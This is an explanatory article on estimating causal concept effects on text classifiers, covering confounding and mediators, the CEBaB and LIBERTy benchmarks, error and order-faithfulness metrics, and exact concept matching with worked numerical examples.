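# Estimating concept effects on classifiers without generative models: matching, regression adjustment and causal proxy models

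## Concept effects and why correlations misstate them

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam, a likely diagnosis, or a star rating. Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, and inspecting a network's parameters reveals almost nothing about why a text received its label. Concept-based explanation instead measures how much a property that people already have a word for changes the classifier's output. Researchers call this property a concept and give it a few possible values. For example, the food quality in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or not mentioned.

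People usually want to measure a concept's effect because someone is about to rely on the classifier. A firm that uses a classifier to rank job applicants would want to know whether an applicant's gender affects the score, and whether it does so more than experience. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show why the ranking of concepts has to be right.

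Suppose a classifier $f$ reads a restaurant review and returns a rating from one to five stars. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written edits, gives the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Suppose $f$ gives this review four stars. The effect of the good food on that rating depends on what $f$ would return for the review the same diner would have written on the same evening, with the same waiter, if the lobster had been terrible. If $f$ would return two stars, the good food raised this review's rating by two stars.

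### The effect on one text and the effect on average

That imagined review is the counterfactual text: the text the author would have written had one concept been different and everything the concept does not cause stayed the same. Write $x$ for the original text, $c$ for the present value of the concept $C$, and $c'$ for the value of interest. The individual concept effect is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = f(x^{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

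where $x^{c \to c'}$ is the counterfactual text. (The abbreviation stands for "individual causal concept effect".) Most classifiers return a probability for each class, so the effect is a list of numbers as well. If $f$ gives the lobster review probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for one to five stars, and gives its counterfactual 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, then the effect of spoiling the lobster is +0.3, +0.3, 0, −0.4 and −0.2. The entries sum to zero, because whatever probability some ratings gain the others lose. Weighting each rating by its probability turns the list into one number, here a fall from 3.8 expected stars to 2.1. A single score is easier to follow, and the examples below use one.

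Strictly, the definition includes an expectation, because the same diner could have described the same bad dinner in several ways. Abraham and colleagues average over the texts that could arise from one fixed state of affairs. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) remove the average by simulating the texts with a language model. They record every source of randomness and hold it fixed, so each change of a concept produces exactly one counterfactual text.

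The second quantity is the average concept effect, which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined first:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

Judea Pearl's notation $do(C = c')$ means setting the concept to $c'$ and letting the consequences follow. Without the *do*, the expression would refer only to texts in which the concept already has that value. The average concept effect is the mean of the individual differences over a population of texts.

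The average effect of a concept can hide differences between inputs. For example, good food might add three stars to a classifier's rating when the review praises the service and one star when it does not. If half of all reviews praise the service, the average effect is two stars, although no single review has that effect. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel, so a CV classifier that favours women for some jobs and men for others may show an average gender effect near zero. Abraham and colleagues therefore based their evaluation on the individual effect, reasoning that the practical question is why a model produced its output for an actual input. Goyal and colleagues preferred the average because they wanted to judge a classifier as a whole before deployment.

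### The text that nobody has

Both effects are hard to compute because nobody observes the counterfactual input. A diner who had one dinner wrote one review of it, and we can't see the review they would have written if the dinner had been different. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that this difficulty remains even though a neural network is fully observed and deterministic. Anyone with access to $f$ can run it on any text as often as they like and get the same output each time, but they still need the counterfactual text to run it on.

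The same unit can't be observed both with and without a treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually credit it to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a forum post that carries either a female or a male icon, never both. The missing quantity in that example is an outcome, the number of likes the post would have received with the other icon. With a classifier, the outcome is easy to compute once the text exists, so the task is to find a stand-in for the missing text, the same text with the concept changed.

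People do edit the original by hand, and this works to some extent, but a concept is seldom confined to one word. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) observe in *CausaLM* that deleting a politician's name from news articles probably won't stop a classifier trained on the remaining text from identifying the politician. An editor has to rework the passage, which costs money, and the result is still a guess at what the original author would have written. Wu and colleagues call such texts approximate counterfactuals even when careful people write them.

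### The difference in means

The cheapest way around the missing text is to ignore it. Collect the reviews that praise the food and the reviews that complain about it, run $f$ on both groups, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$\mathrm{CONEXP}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C = c'] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C = c]$$

Goyal and colleagues named this estimator CONEXP, for conditional expectation, and used it as a baseline. It is the formula for the average concept effect without the *do* operator.

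An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the classifier follows the rule

score = 1 + 2·food + 1·service

where food is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it complains, and service works the same way. Good food then adds exactly two stars to any review whatever. Now suppose that restaurants which cook well also tend to train their waiters, so that 80% of good-food reviews praise the service and only 20% of bad-food reviews do. With 100 reviews of each kind, the pool looks like this:

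| Food | Service | Reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 80 | 4 |
| Good | Bad | 20 | 3 |
| Bad | Good | 20 | 2 |
| Bad | Bad | 80 | 1 |

The good-food reviews average (80 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 3.8. The bad-food reviews average (20 × 2 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.2. The difference in means is 2.6, but the true effect is 2.

The extra 0.6 stars come from praise for the service, which adds one star and appears 60 percentage points more often in the good-food reviews (1 × 0.6 = 0.6). For any score that adds up the effects of its concepts, the difference in means equals the true effect plus, for each other concept, that concept's effect times the gap in how often it appears in the two groups.

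More data does not remove the error. A million reviews in the same proportions would still give 2.6, only with a smaller error bar. The difference in means can also understate the effect. If the best cooking came from places with brusque waiters, so that the 80% and 20% were swapped, the difference would be 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. If the classifier looked only at service, the original pool would still give a "food effect" of 0.6. CONEXP also returns the same figure for every review, because its formula does not depend on the text being explained.

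Goyal and colleagues showed the same failure in networks trained on simple images. Each image contained one red or green bar, and the network classified it as horizontal or vertical. The researchers could recolour a bar without changing anything else in the image, so they knew the true effect of colour. In a dataset where 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the network learned to ignore colour. The true effect was 0.00, but CONEXP gave 0.21. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did use colour. The true effect rose to 0.58, but CONEXP gave 1.00.

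If there were equally many bars of each orientation and a network sorted them perfectly without regard to colour, the difference in means would be 0.20 in the first dataset and 0.98 in the second, because most red bars are horizontal. CONEXP was close to those values both times, although one network ignored colour and the other relied on it. It therefore depended almost entirely on the make-up of the dataset rather than on the network.

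The same pattern appeared in photographs, in a milder form. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into 60% of bathroom scenes and 40% of shower scenes. They measured a true effect of 0.13, but CONEXP estimated 0.23. CONEXP overstated the effect in every biased dataset they tried.

### Confounding concepts and mediators

In the invented reviews, praise for the service is a confounding concept because it is correlated with the target concept and also changes the model's output. Both conditions are necessary. A remark about parking that appears mostly in good-food reviews does not bias the comparison if it has no effect on $f$'s output. Nor does a concept with a large effect on the output, if it is equally common in both groups.

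Concepts often occur together in natural data. Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles appear together so often that many explanation methods would list "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle", even for a classifier whose output hardly changes when someone edits the cars out. Feder and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier that reads political news. Its output may correlate strongly with mentions of one politician, and an auditor may conclude that the classifier is politically biased, when the cause is the angry adjectives that journalists happen to use in articles about that politician.

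A concept can affect a classifier's predictions even if it has no effect on the true label. The survey by Feder and colleagues describes a diagnosis classifier trained on records from several hospitals, each with its own formatting habits and mix of patients. Such a classifier can learn to rely on formatting marks, which have no bearing on anyone's health. Formatting then has a real effect on the classifier, and a good estimator should report it. Confounding is a different problem because it makes the estimate of a concept's effect on the classifier wrong.

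A mediator is a concept that the target concept causes and that in turn changes the text. In the hiring data that Toker and colleagues simulate, for example, gender influences the hiring label only through other things, such as education and work experience. To find what the classifier would have predicted had the applicant been a man, the counterfactual CV must therefore also change these details to what the simulation would then have given him.

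Gat and colleagues explain that an estimator of a concept's total effect should hold confounding concepts fixed and let mediators change. To estimate only the direct effect of gender, with education and experience left as they were, it should hold those mediators fixed as well.

The table of 200 reviews doesn't show whether service is a confounder or a mediator. The account above assumed that good restaurants both cook well and train their waiters, which makes service a confounder and 2 the correct effect of good food. But good food might instead put diners in a generous mood, raising the share of reviews that praise the service from 20% to 80%. Then service is a mediator, the total effect of good food is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, and the crude difference in means is correct. Because the data are the same in both cases, someone has to specify which one holds. For this reason, Gat and colleagues list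 a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, as the first requirement of any method that estimates causal effects.

### Estimating without a generator

Goyal and colleagues tried to generate the missing input. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that draws an image from a random code and a stated concept value. Two images with the same code but different concept values form a counterfactual pair. On the bars, the average difference between such pairs was 0.02 when the true effect was 0.00, and 0.59 when it was 0.58. A variant that redrew a real image did much worse on the second dataset, with an estimate of 0.30. The researchers also acknowledged that a generator can learn the correlation it is supposed to remove, for example by drawing a car whenever it is asked for a bicycle.

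No such generator was available for text in 2020, when Feder and colleagues judged that training a model to rewrite a text with only one concept changed was intractable in most cases. They looked instead for an estimator that needs only observational data. They trained a second copy of the classifier's language model to forget the concept, then compared the classifier's outputs on the original and the altered representations. Abraham and colleagues later compared this method with several that take less computation, including the simplest form of matching, which uses a real review with the right concept values in place of the missing counterfactual.

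Large language models have since made rewriting routine. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a model rewrite a sentence about a papaya to change the fruit's softness but not its colour, then checks whether the colour changed anyway. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for features in texts where a classifier over-predicts some label. Because that pattern does not establish causation, it then generates versions of the texts without the feature and tests whether the label's probability falls.

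Gat and colleagues list three drawbacks of rewriting: it is slow, it is expensive, and an organisation may not be allowed to send private data to an outside server. They measured matching as up to 1,000 times faster. A fluent rewrite can also be inaccurate. Gat and colleagues found that rewriting did better than matching, but Toker and colleagues found the reverse on their simulated data.

Estimators that don't use a rewriting model have fairly modest requirements. They need a pool of real examples, concept labels for those examples, and query access to $f$, meaning that one can submit a text and see the output. Toker and colleagues allow 500 texts for each of their datasets. The labels come from human annotators or from a concept predictor, a small classifier trained to predict the concept values of a text. Matching and regression on concept labels don't use the weights of $f$. A causal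 proxy model, which is a second network trained to imitate $f$, also learns from the outputs of $f$. Its training pairs come from either human edits or real texts that differ in the right concept.

Goyal and colleagues rejected standard statistical adjustment for confounding because accounting for every factor correlated with a concept is infeasible in most cases. Their objection applies to every estimator that relies on labels. When the table of reviews includes the service column, adjustment is easy. We compare good food with bad food separately among reviews that praise the service (4 − 2) and those that do not (3 − 1), and the difference is 2 in both groups. Without service labels, the same procedure gives 2.6.

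## How estimates are scored against reference effects

Scoring an estimator requires counterfactual texts, even though the estimator works without them. A benchmark therefore provides pairs of texts, each an original and its counterfactual. The reference effect is the difference between the outputs of the explained model $f$ on the two texts. The estimator receives the original text and the new value of the concept, but not the counterfactual text, and its score depends on how close its estimate comes to the reference effect.

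Each reference effect belongs to one classifier. A new classifier needs new reference effects, but these cost only two queries per pair.

### Reviews that crowdworkers edited

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. It covers four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown (the review gives no opinion). The researchers gave crowdworkers a review and one goal, such as making the food bad or hiding the reviewer's opinion of the noise, and asked them to change nothing else. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts.

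Five workers then judged the four concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A majority label requires agreement from at least three of the five. The majority label matched the editor's goal in 99% of the edits, and 88% of the texts received a majority star rating. Many edits changed much more than an adjective, with the share of characters changed clustering around 28% and 77%.

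Estimates are tested on edit pairs, which are two versions of the same original text whose labels differ for exactly one concept. Neither has to be the original. For example, if one worker edits a review to say the lobster was terrible and another deletes the mention of the lobster, the two edited reviews form a pair in which food goes from negative to unknown. The four concepts have nearly 9,800 pairs in total, spread unevenly: food has 1,316 pairs between negative and unknown, while noise has 208. Each concept has three possible values, so it can change in six ways, counting each direction separately, which gives 24 changes in all.

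Abraham and colleagues kept all texts derived from the same original in the same part of the data, so that no model is tested on a variant of a text it was trained on. They also made two training sets. The inclusive set has 11,728 texts, both originals and edits. The exclusive set has 1,755, one from each group of texts that share an original. A classifier trained on both a review and its edited version could learn the effect of food by comparing them, and nobody has such pairs outside a benchmark. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive set.

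Gat and colleagues made a cheaper test set in the same way, with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the crowdworkers. They took tweets about five subjects, including abortion, climate change and feminism, that people had already labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the subject. GPT-4 rewrote 70% of them to sound as if the writer had a certain age, gender or job, such as a teenager or a farmer. The researchers assigned these profiles so that they correlated with the stance, which gave a classifier a correlation to learn. GPT-4 then wrote six counterfactuals for each of the 500 test tweets. The reference effects therefore depend on how well a language model writes counterfactuals, and Gat and colleagues caution that this matters when another language model's rewrites score well on the set.

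### Texts regenerated from a causal model

For LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues replaced the editors with a simulation. They first decide which concepts influence which, and then give each concept an equation that computes its value from its causes and some random noise. In the CV data, for example, education follows

$$\text{education} = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \text{noise}\big)$$

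with the result kept between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). The other concepts enter as number codes too. Women have code 0 and men code 1.

A woman whose race and age group both have code 1 and whose noise term is 0.4 has an education score of 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her counterfactual keeps the noise at 0.4 but sets gender to 1, which raises the score to 1.6. This rounds to 2, a master's degree. Professional certificates depend on education and work experience through 0.15 × (education + experience) plus noise. If experience has code 1 in both cases and this noise term is 0.1, the woman's total is 0.4 and the man's is 0.55, so after rounding only he has a certificate. Changing gender also changes education and certificates because both are mediators.

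The language model GPT-4o writes each text from the concept values, a persona (a few invented facts about the writer's work, hobbies or motives) and a template (an outline). For the CVs and the medical posts, the templates come from real personal statements and forum posts. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word, and the same instructions should produce the same text. If it picked words at random, nobody could hold that randomness fixed between a text and its counterfactual, and the two would often tell different stories. Temperature zero alone would give one bland text for each combination of concept values, so the personas and templates add variety.

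To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the recorded noise, persona and template, set one concept to its new value and recompute every concept downstream of it. GPT-4o then writes the text again from the new list of values, without seeing the original text or the equations. In one of their sample interviews, a male nurse on a psychiatric ward becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The department changes too because gender is one of its causes in that simulation.

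LIBERTy has three tasks:

| Task | Text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview of a nurse by a personnel officer | No violence, verbal, physical | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended | 998 | 313 |

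Each task has 1,500 texts for the explained model in addition to the 500 for the estimators, and none of these come with counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues randomly chose three concept changes for each test text. They adapted the causal diagram for workplace violence from an epidemiological study of nurses in Minnesota. In disease detection, the arrows run from the label to the concepts because the illness causes the symptoms, so the classifier has to infer the illness from its symptoms.

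Thirteen graduates checked a sample of 349 texts and 312 pairs. They rated fluency at 4.85 out of 5 on average and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts. For the CVs they found only 84.7%, which Toker and colleagues think is probably because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details. This weakens the CV task, because if a change of race doesn't appear in the text, $f$ can respond only to whatever else GPT-4o reworded. The annotators also judged how likely it was that the same person had written both texts of a pair in parallel worlds. The average was 4.44 out of 5, and the CVs again scored lowest, at 4.07.

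### Three distances

An effect on a classifier with three classes is a list of three numbers, so there are several ways to say how far an estimate lies from the reference effect. Abraham and colleagues used three. Write $r$ for the reference effect, $e$ for the estimate and $\|\cdot\|$ for the length of a vector:

$$\mathrm{L2} = \|r - e\|, \qquad \mathrm{cosine} = 1 - \frac{r \cdot e}{\|r\|\,\|e\|}, \qquad \mathrm{norm\ difference} = \big|\,\|r\| - \|e\|\,\big|$$

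The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Cosine distance compares only their directions, that is, which classes gain and which lose. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one. The difference of norms compares only their sizes.

Suppose improving the food moves half of the classifier's probability from the lowest rating to the highest, so $r = (-0.5, 0, +0.5)$, and the estimator returns $e = (-0.1, 0, +0.1)$. The estimate has the right direction, so the cosine distance is 0. The length of $r$ is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$ and that of $e$ is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01} \approx 0.14$, so the norms differ by about 0.57. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.16 + 0.16}$, also about 0.57.

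Suppose another estimator returns $(0, -0.5, +0.5)$. It gets the size of the effect right but takes the probability from the wrong class. The difference of norms is 0, the cosine distance is 0.5 and the L2 distance is 0.71. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances as a single error distance. This is 0.38 for the estimate that was too small and 0.40 for the one that used the wrong class. The two different faults get nearly the same score, so anyone who cares about one of them needs the separate distances.

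Scores can be compared directly only when they are for the same model and task. Abraham and colleagues included a random estimator, which takes the difference between two random probability vectors. Its L2 distance was 0.94 for the language model BERT trained to predict one of five star ratings, and 0.60 for BERT trained only to tell good reviews from bad ones. An L2 distance of 0.60 would therefore be no better than guessing on the two-class task, but better than any estimator they tried on the five-class BERT model.

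Small effects are also hard to score. An estimator that always predicts an effect near zero gets an L2 distance close to the size of the reference effect, which looks excellent whenever the classifier hardly responds to the concept. Cosine distance, by contrast, can heavily penalize negligible errors. If the reference effect is (−0.01, 0, +0.01) and the estimate is (+0.01, 0, −0.01), the cosine distance is 2, the worst possible value.

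Both faults show up in the results of Gat and colleagues, who explained two stance classifiers for tweets. They trained one on the original stance labels and the other on new labels from GPT-4, which labelled tweets neutral much more often. The writer's age, gender and job had weaker effects on the classifier with the new labels. With one language model rewrite per tweet, the estimates had an L2 distance of 0.22 for the classifier with the new labels and 0.36 for the one with the original labels. The cosine distances were 0.74 and 0.65, so the classifier with the new labels looked easier to explain by L2 distance but harder by cosine distance.

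Toker and colleagues average the errors first over the texts for each concept change and then over the changes, so a change with few pairs counts as much as one with many.

### Whether the ranking is right

Many explanation methods return importance scores on their own scale, so the distance between a score and the reference effect means little. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. A method meets it if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect.

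Toker and colleagues turned the requirement into a score for single texts. They take two concept changes to the same text and ask, for each class, which of the two raises the probability of that class more. The score is the share of classes for which the estimates and the reference effects give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{OF} = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\big\{k : \mathrm{sign}(r_{1k} - r_{2k}) = \mathrm{sign}(e_{1k} - e_{2k})\big\}$$

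Here $K$ is the number of classes, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two changes. Toker and colleagues average this over texts and over all pairs of changes.

Continue with the reference effect of better food, (−0.5, 0, +0.5), and its estimate, (−0.1, 0, +0.1). Let better service have a reference effect of (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3) and an estimate of (−0.04, −0.06, +0.10). Subtracting service from food gives:

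| | Low rating | Middle rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effects | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Estimates | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |

The signs agree for the low and the middle rating. For the high rating the estimates are tied, but the reference effects are not. Read literally, the definition treats a zero as agreeing only with another zero, so the score is two out of three, or 0.67. If the service estimate had been (−0.04, −0.02, +0.06), exactly a fifth of its reference effect, as the food estimate is, the score would have been 1. An estimator can therefore shrink every effect to a fifth of its size without lowering its score.

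Guessing the order at random, without ties, scores 0.5 on average. Ties can lower the score much further, even when no pair is reversed. An estimator that assigns every change the same effect has a tie in every class and scores 0 unless the reference effects are also tied. In disease detection, a language model's rewrites scored only 0.10 when the explained model was Meta's Llama-3.1. Ties are a likely reason, since a classifier that gives the same answer to several rewritten posts produces identical estimates for them. The score also penalizes a reversed pair equally whether the two effects are nearly equal or very different.

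To rank whole concepts, Toker and colleagues compute one importance value per concept by summing the absolute average effects over the classes and taking the mean over all changes of the concept. They then check whether each pair of concepts is in the same order as in the reference ranking. The nurse and disease tasks have seven concepts each, so there are only 21 pairs per task. One swapped pair changes the score by almost 0.05, so small gaps between methods on a single task and model are weak evidence that one is better.

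### What a reference effect stands for

A counterfactual in CEBaB, like any hand edit, is a guess at what the diner would have written. The five labellers check whether the food now reads as bad, but they cannot tell whether the diner would have written that review.

A few of the edits that Abraham and colleagues print change much more than the intended concept. One pair is meant to differ only in ambiance, which goes from negative to unknown. The texts are "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", rated one star, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", rated five. The edit reversed the opinion of the whole visit, so the pair's reference effect for ambiance is really the effect of that larger change.

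Two workers given the same review and the same goal also write different edits. CEBaB contains 176 such pairs of edits. In most of the 132 cases where both versions had a majority rating, the ratings differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the editing adds some noise without much effect on the final rating. But the reference effect uses only one of the reviews the diner might have written, so even an estimator that returned the exact average effect over all of them would have an error distance above zero.

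Toker and colleagues make the stronger objection that a test against human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing. This matters most for language models that rewrite the text, because they do the same job as the crowdworkers in much the same way. It matters less for matching, which uses reviews that other diners wrote about different meals.

The two benchmarks also measure different effects, because CEBaB's edit pairs hold the other three concepts fixed, while LIBERTy lets the mediators change. In the earlier example of 200 reviews, with service as a mediator, a CEBaB-style reference effect of good food would be 2 stars, while LIBERTy-style effects would average 2.6. An estimator that holds every other concept fixed therefore suits CEBaB but not LIBERTy.

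LIBERTy's reference effects are exact, but only for the process that Toker and colleagues invented. In their equation for education, race is a number from 0 to 3, so schooling rises in equal steps from Black to Hispanic to White to Asian applicants. This is unrealistic, but Toker and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to be realistic, because the benchmark measures how $f$ responds to texts, and $f$ responds to artificial texts as it does to any others. That is a good defence of the reference effects, but a weaker reason to expect the same ranking of estimators on real text. The 500 texts available for matching come from the same language model and the same kinds of template as the counterfactuals, and an organisation's own documents will seldom be so uniform.

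Although the reference effect is exact, it includes the effect of everything else GPT-4o rewords. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams and raising client engagement, which the original does not. If $f$ rates applicants higher for leadership, the reference effect of a better-off background includes that increase. Averaging over many CVs cancels these differences unless GPT-4o tends to give better-off applicants more impressive experience.

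## Matching on concept labels

Matching replaces the missing counterfactual with a real text that already has the new value of the concept. The simplest version, exact concept matching, requires the two texts to have the same value for every other concept. Abraham and colleagues included it in CEBaB as a baseline called Approx, for "approximate counterfactuals".

To estimate the effect of changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ in a text $x$:

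1. Predict the value of every concept in $x$. A new input has no human labels, so a concept predictor has to supply them.
2. Replace the target concept's value with $c'$ and keep the other values.
3. Find every text in the candidate pool that has exactly this combination of values.
4. Draw one of them at random. This is the match, $m$.
5. Run the classifier on both texts and subtract: the estimate is $f(m) - f(x)$.

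Suppose someone wants to know how much the rude waiter lowered the rating of "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The concept predictors should return positive for food and ambiance, negative for service and unknown for noise. The match must therefore be positive for food, ambiance and service, and must not mention noise. Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as an example that fits. They contrast it with a review that has the wrong value for all four concepts, because it complains of bland food and loud chaos and never mentions the service.

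With invented outputs for the classifier, the estimate looks like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Expected stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (lobster, rude waiter) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Match (pizza, good service) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Estimated effect | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

In CEBaB, the reference effect would come from the human edit "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". If $f$ gave that text 4.8 expected stars, the reference effect would be +1.0 and the estimate would be 0.3 stars too low. The edit and the matched text have the same labels, but "cozy" is weaker praise than "excellent".

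The choice of match does not depend on $f$, so the same matches can be used for any number of classifiers. Matching is also fast. Gat and colleagues timed exact matching at 0.86 seconds for one review and 1.95 seconds for 100, with nearly all of that time spent on the concept predictors. Rewriting the same reviews with ChatGPT took 2.45 and 245 seconds. The thousandfold speed-up they report is for a different matching method, which needs one network instead of three predictors.

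Averaging these estimates gives the average concept effect, provided the average covers the whole population. In the earlier example, good food adds three stars if a review praises the service and one star if it does not. In the table of 200 reviews, 80% of the good-food reviews and 20% of the bad-food ones praise the service. Matching only the good-food reviews gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 stars, and matching only the bad-food reviews gives 1.4, while the average effect is 2. Gat and colleagues therefore match in both directions. If a text has neither value, such as a review that never mentions the food, it gets one match for each value, and the estimate is the difference between the two matches.

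### Which concepts to hold fixed

Under the original rule, good food adds two stars and good service adds one. Matching the 200 reviews on food alone gives an effect of 2.6 stars, the same as the difference in means. When reviews are also matched on service, every pair differs by exactly 2 stars, which is the true effect when service is a confounding concept.

Exact matching controls for every labelled concept that could confound the estimate, because the match agrees with the original on all of them. Gat and colleagues also describe it as controlling for all of them, but Abraham and colleagues list it among the methods that do not control for confounding concepts.

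Which concepts a match should hold fixed depends on the effect being estimated, so holding more fixed is not always better. Gat and colleagues use the example of a patient who writes to an online doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so loss of taste is a confounding concept when the target is the cough. A bad cough can also cause a sore throat, which makes the sore throat a mediator. To estimate the total effect of the cough on a diagnosis classifier, the match should agree on loss of taste but need not agree on the sore throat. To estimate the direct effect, it should agree on both.

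Pearl's back-door criterion is the general rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed when estimating a total effect. None of them may be an effect of the target, and together they must block every path between the target and the output that starts with an arrow into the target. In CEBaB, one such path runs from the service back to the evening as a whole, then through the food and the text to the classifier's output, and holding the food fixed blocks it. Gat and colleagues apply the rule to all four concepts and conclude that a match for a change in service should agree on food, ambiance and noise.

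By the same rule, the match should not have to agree on the diner's own star rating. Food and service both affect the rating, so a review with better service but the same rating will usually be worse in some other way, such as the food. Matching on the rating would pair the rude waiter and excellent lobster with a friendly waiter and mediocre lobster, which would shrink the estimated effect of service towards zero.

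In LIBERTy's disease detection task, the match should include the true label, which is the disease, whereas the label must be left out in the other benchmark. The disease causes both light sensitivity and headaches, and light sensitivity also makes headaches worse. Estimating the total effect of light sensitivity requires letting headaches vary, so only holding the disease fixed blocks the path between the two symptoms that runs through the disease.

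### Mediators and LIBERTy's reference effects

Toker and colleagues hold every other concept fixed in exact matching, although their reference effects let mediators change. The male psychiatric nurse's counterfactual is a female intensive care nurse, but exact matching would pair him with a female psychiatric nurse.

The difference doesn't affect every concept. Of the 22 concepts in LIBERTy's three tasks, 13 influence at least one other concept, not counting the label. The other nine, such as a nurse's department or a patient's fever, influence nothing except, in some tasks, the label, so holding everything else fixed gives their total effect.

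Even where there is a mediator, changing the concept often leaves it the same. In the CV task, gender influences other concepts only through education. It shifts the education score by 0.4 before rounding, which changes the rounded value in about 40% of cases. In the other 60%, education and everything that depends on it stay the same, so exact matching looks for the right kind of text.

Whether it is better to hold the mediator fixed when explaining a single text depends on how strongly the target changes the mediator. Suppose that service is a mediator and that the food in the 100 good-food reviews changes to bad. Suppose also that 60 of the 80 diners who praised the service would no longer praise it, and that the 20 who complained about it would still complain. The true effect is then −3 stars for those 60 reviews and −2 for the other 40. Exact matching holds service fixed and always estimates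 −2, so it is wrong by one star for 60 reviews. Matching on food alone gives the correct average of −2.6 and is wrong by one star for about 32 reviews.

Now suppose bad food would change the service remark in only 10 of the 80 reviews. Exact matching is then wrong for those 10 reviews, and matching on food alone is wrong for about 42. The second method picks its match at random, which brings in service remarks that have nothing to do with the change in food. Here that does more harm than exact matching does by ignoring a weak mediator.

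A rewriting experiment by Toker and colleagues is consistent with this. They asked Google's Gemini to rewrite CVs with four different prompts, including one that told it to keep all other concepts fixed and one that told it to keep the confounding concepts fixed but let the mediators vary. They call the mediator-varying prompt the best and use it in their main comparison, but it ranks third in their published averages, with an error distance of 0.57 against 0.54 for keeping all other concepts fixed. The prompt did not include the simulation's equations, so Gemini had to guess how much each mediator should change, and a wrong guess can produce a larger error than leaving the mediator unchanged.

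The direct effect is not a good substitute for the total effect in an audit. A firm may want to know whether its classifier penalizes women, and the classifier may do so through education. Exact matching on education compares a woman with a man who has the same degree, so it misses any part of the penalty that comes from a difference in degrees. The firm needs to decide which effect it wants to know before it chooses the concepts to match on.

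### Combinations that no text has

Exact matching can also fail when the pool contains no suitable text. CEBaB has four concepts with three values each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Gat and colleagues used half of their 1,463 training reviews as the candidate pool, or about 730. If the reviews were spread evenly, each combination would have about nine.

Reviews are not spread evenly across concept labels, because diners write about some things much more than others. Only 1,365 of the 9,541 texts with noise labels in CEBaB praise the noise level, including reviews that crowdworkers edited on request. At the same rate, about 104 reviews in the pool would praise it, and they would have to cover all 27 combinations of the other three concepts. Gat and colleagues note that the set of valid matches can be empty, in which case exact matching gives no estimate.

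Confounding makes the problem worse because it makes the combinations that matching requires rare. In the table of 200 reviews, the 80 that praise both food and service have to be matched to reviews with bad food and good service, and there are only 20 of those. If good food and good service always occurred together, there would be none, and no matching method could separate the two effects.

Each additional three-valued concept triples the number of combinations, so eight such concepts make 6,561. LIBERTy's concepts vary in their number of values and, not counting the label, form 3,456 combinations in the workplace violence and CV screening tasks and 2,187 in disease detection. Each task has only 500 texts for matching, so at least 85% of the combinations have no text in the first two tasks, and at least 77% have none in disease detection.

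One remedy for empty combinations is to match on fewer concepts. To estimate the total effect of gender on a CV classifier, we can match texts on race and age group only, and let education and everything after it in the causal order vary. The roughly 250 men then fall into 12 combinations, with an average of about 21 texts each. Leaving these mediators unmatched is also correct for the total effect, which includes the effects that pass through them. This remedy does not work for direct effects, which require matching on the mediators too.

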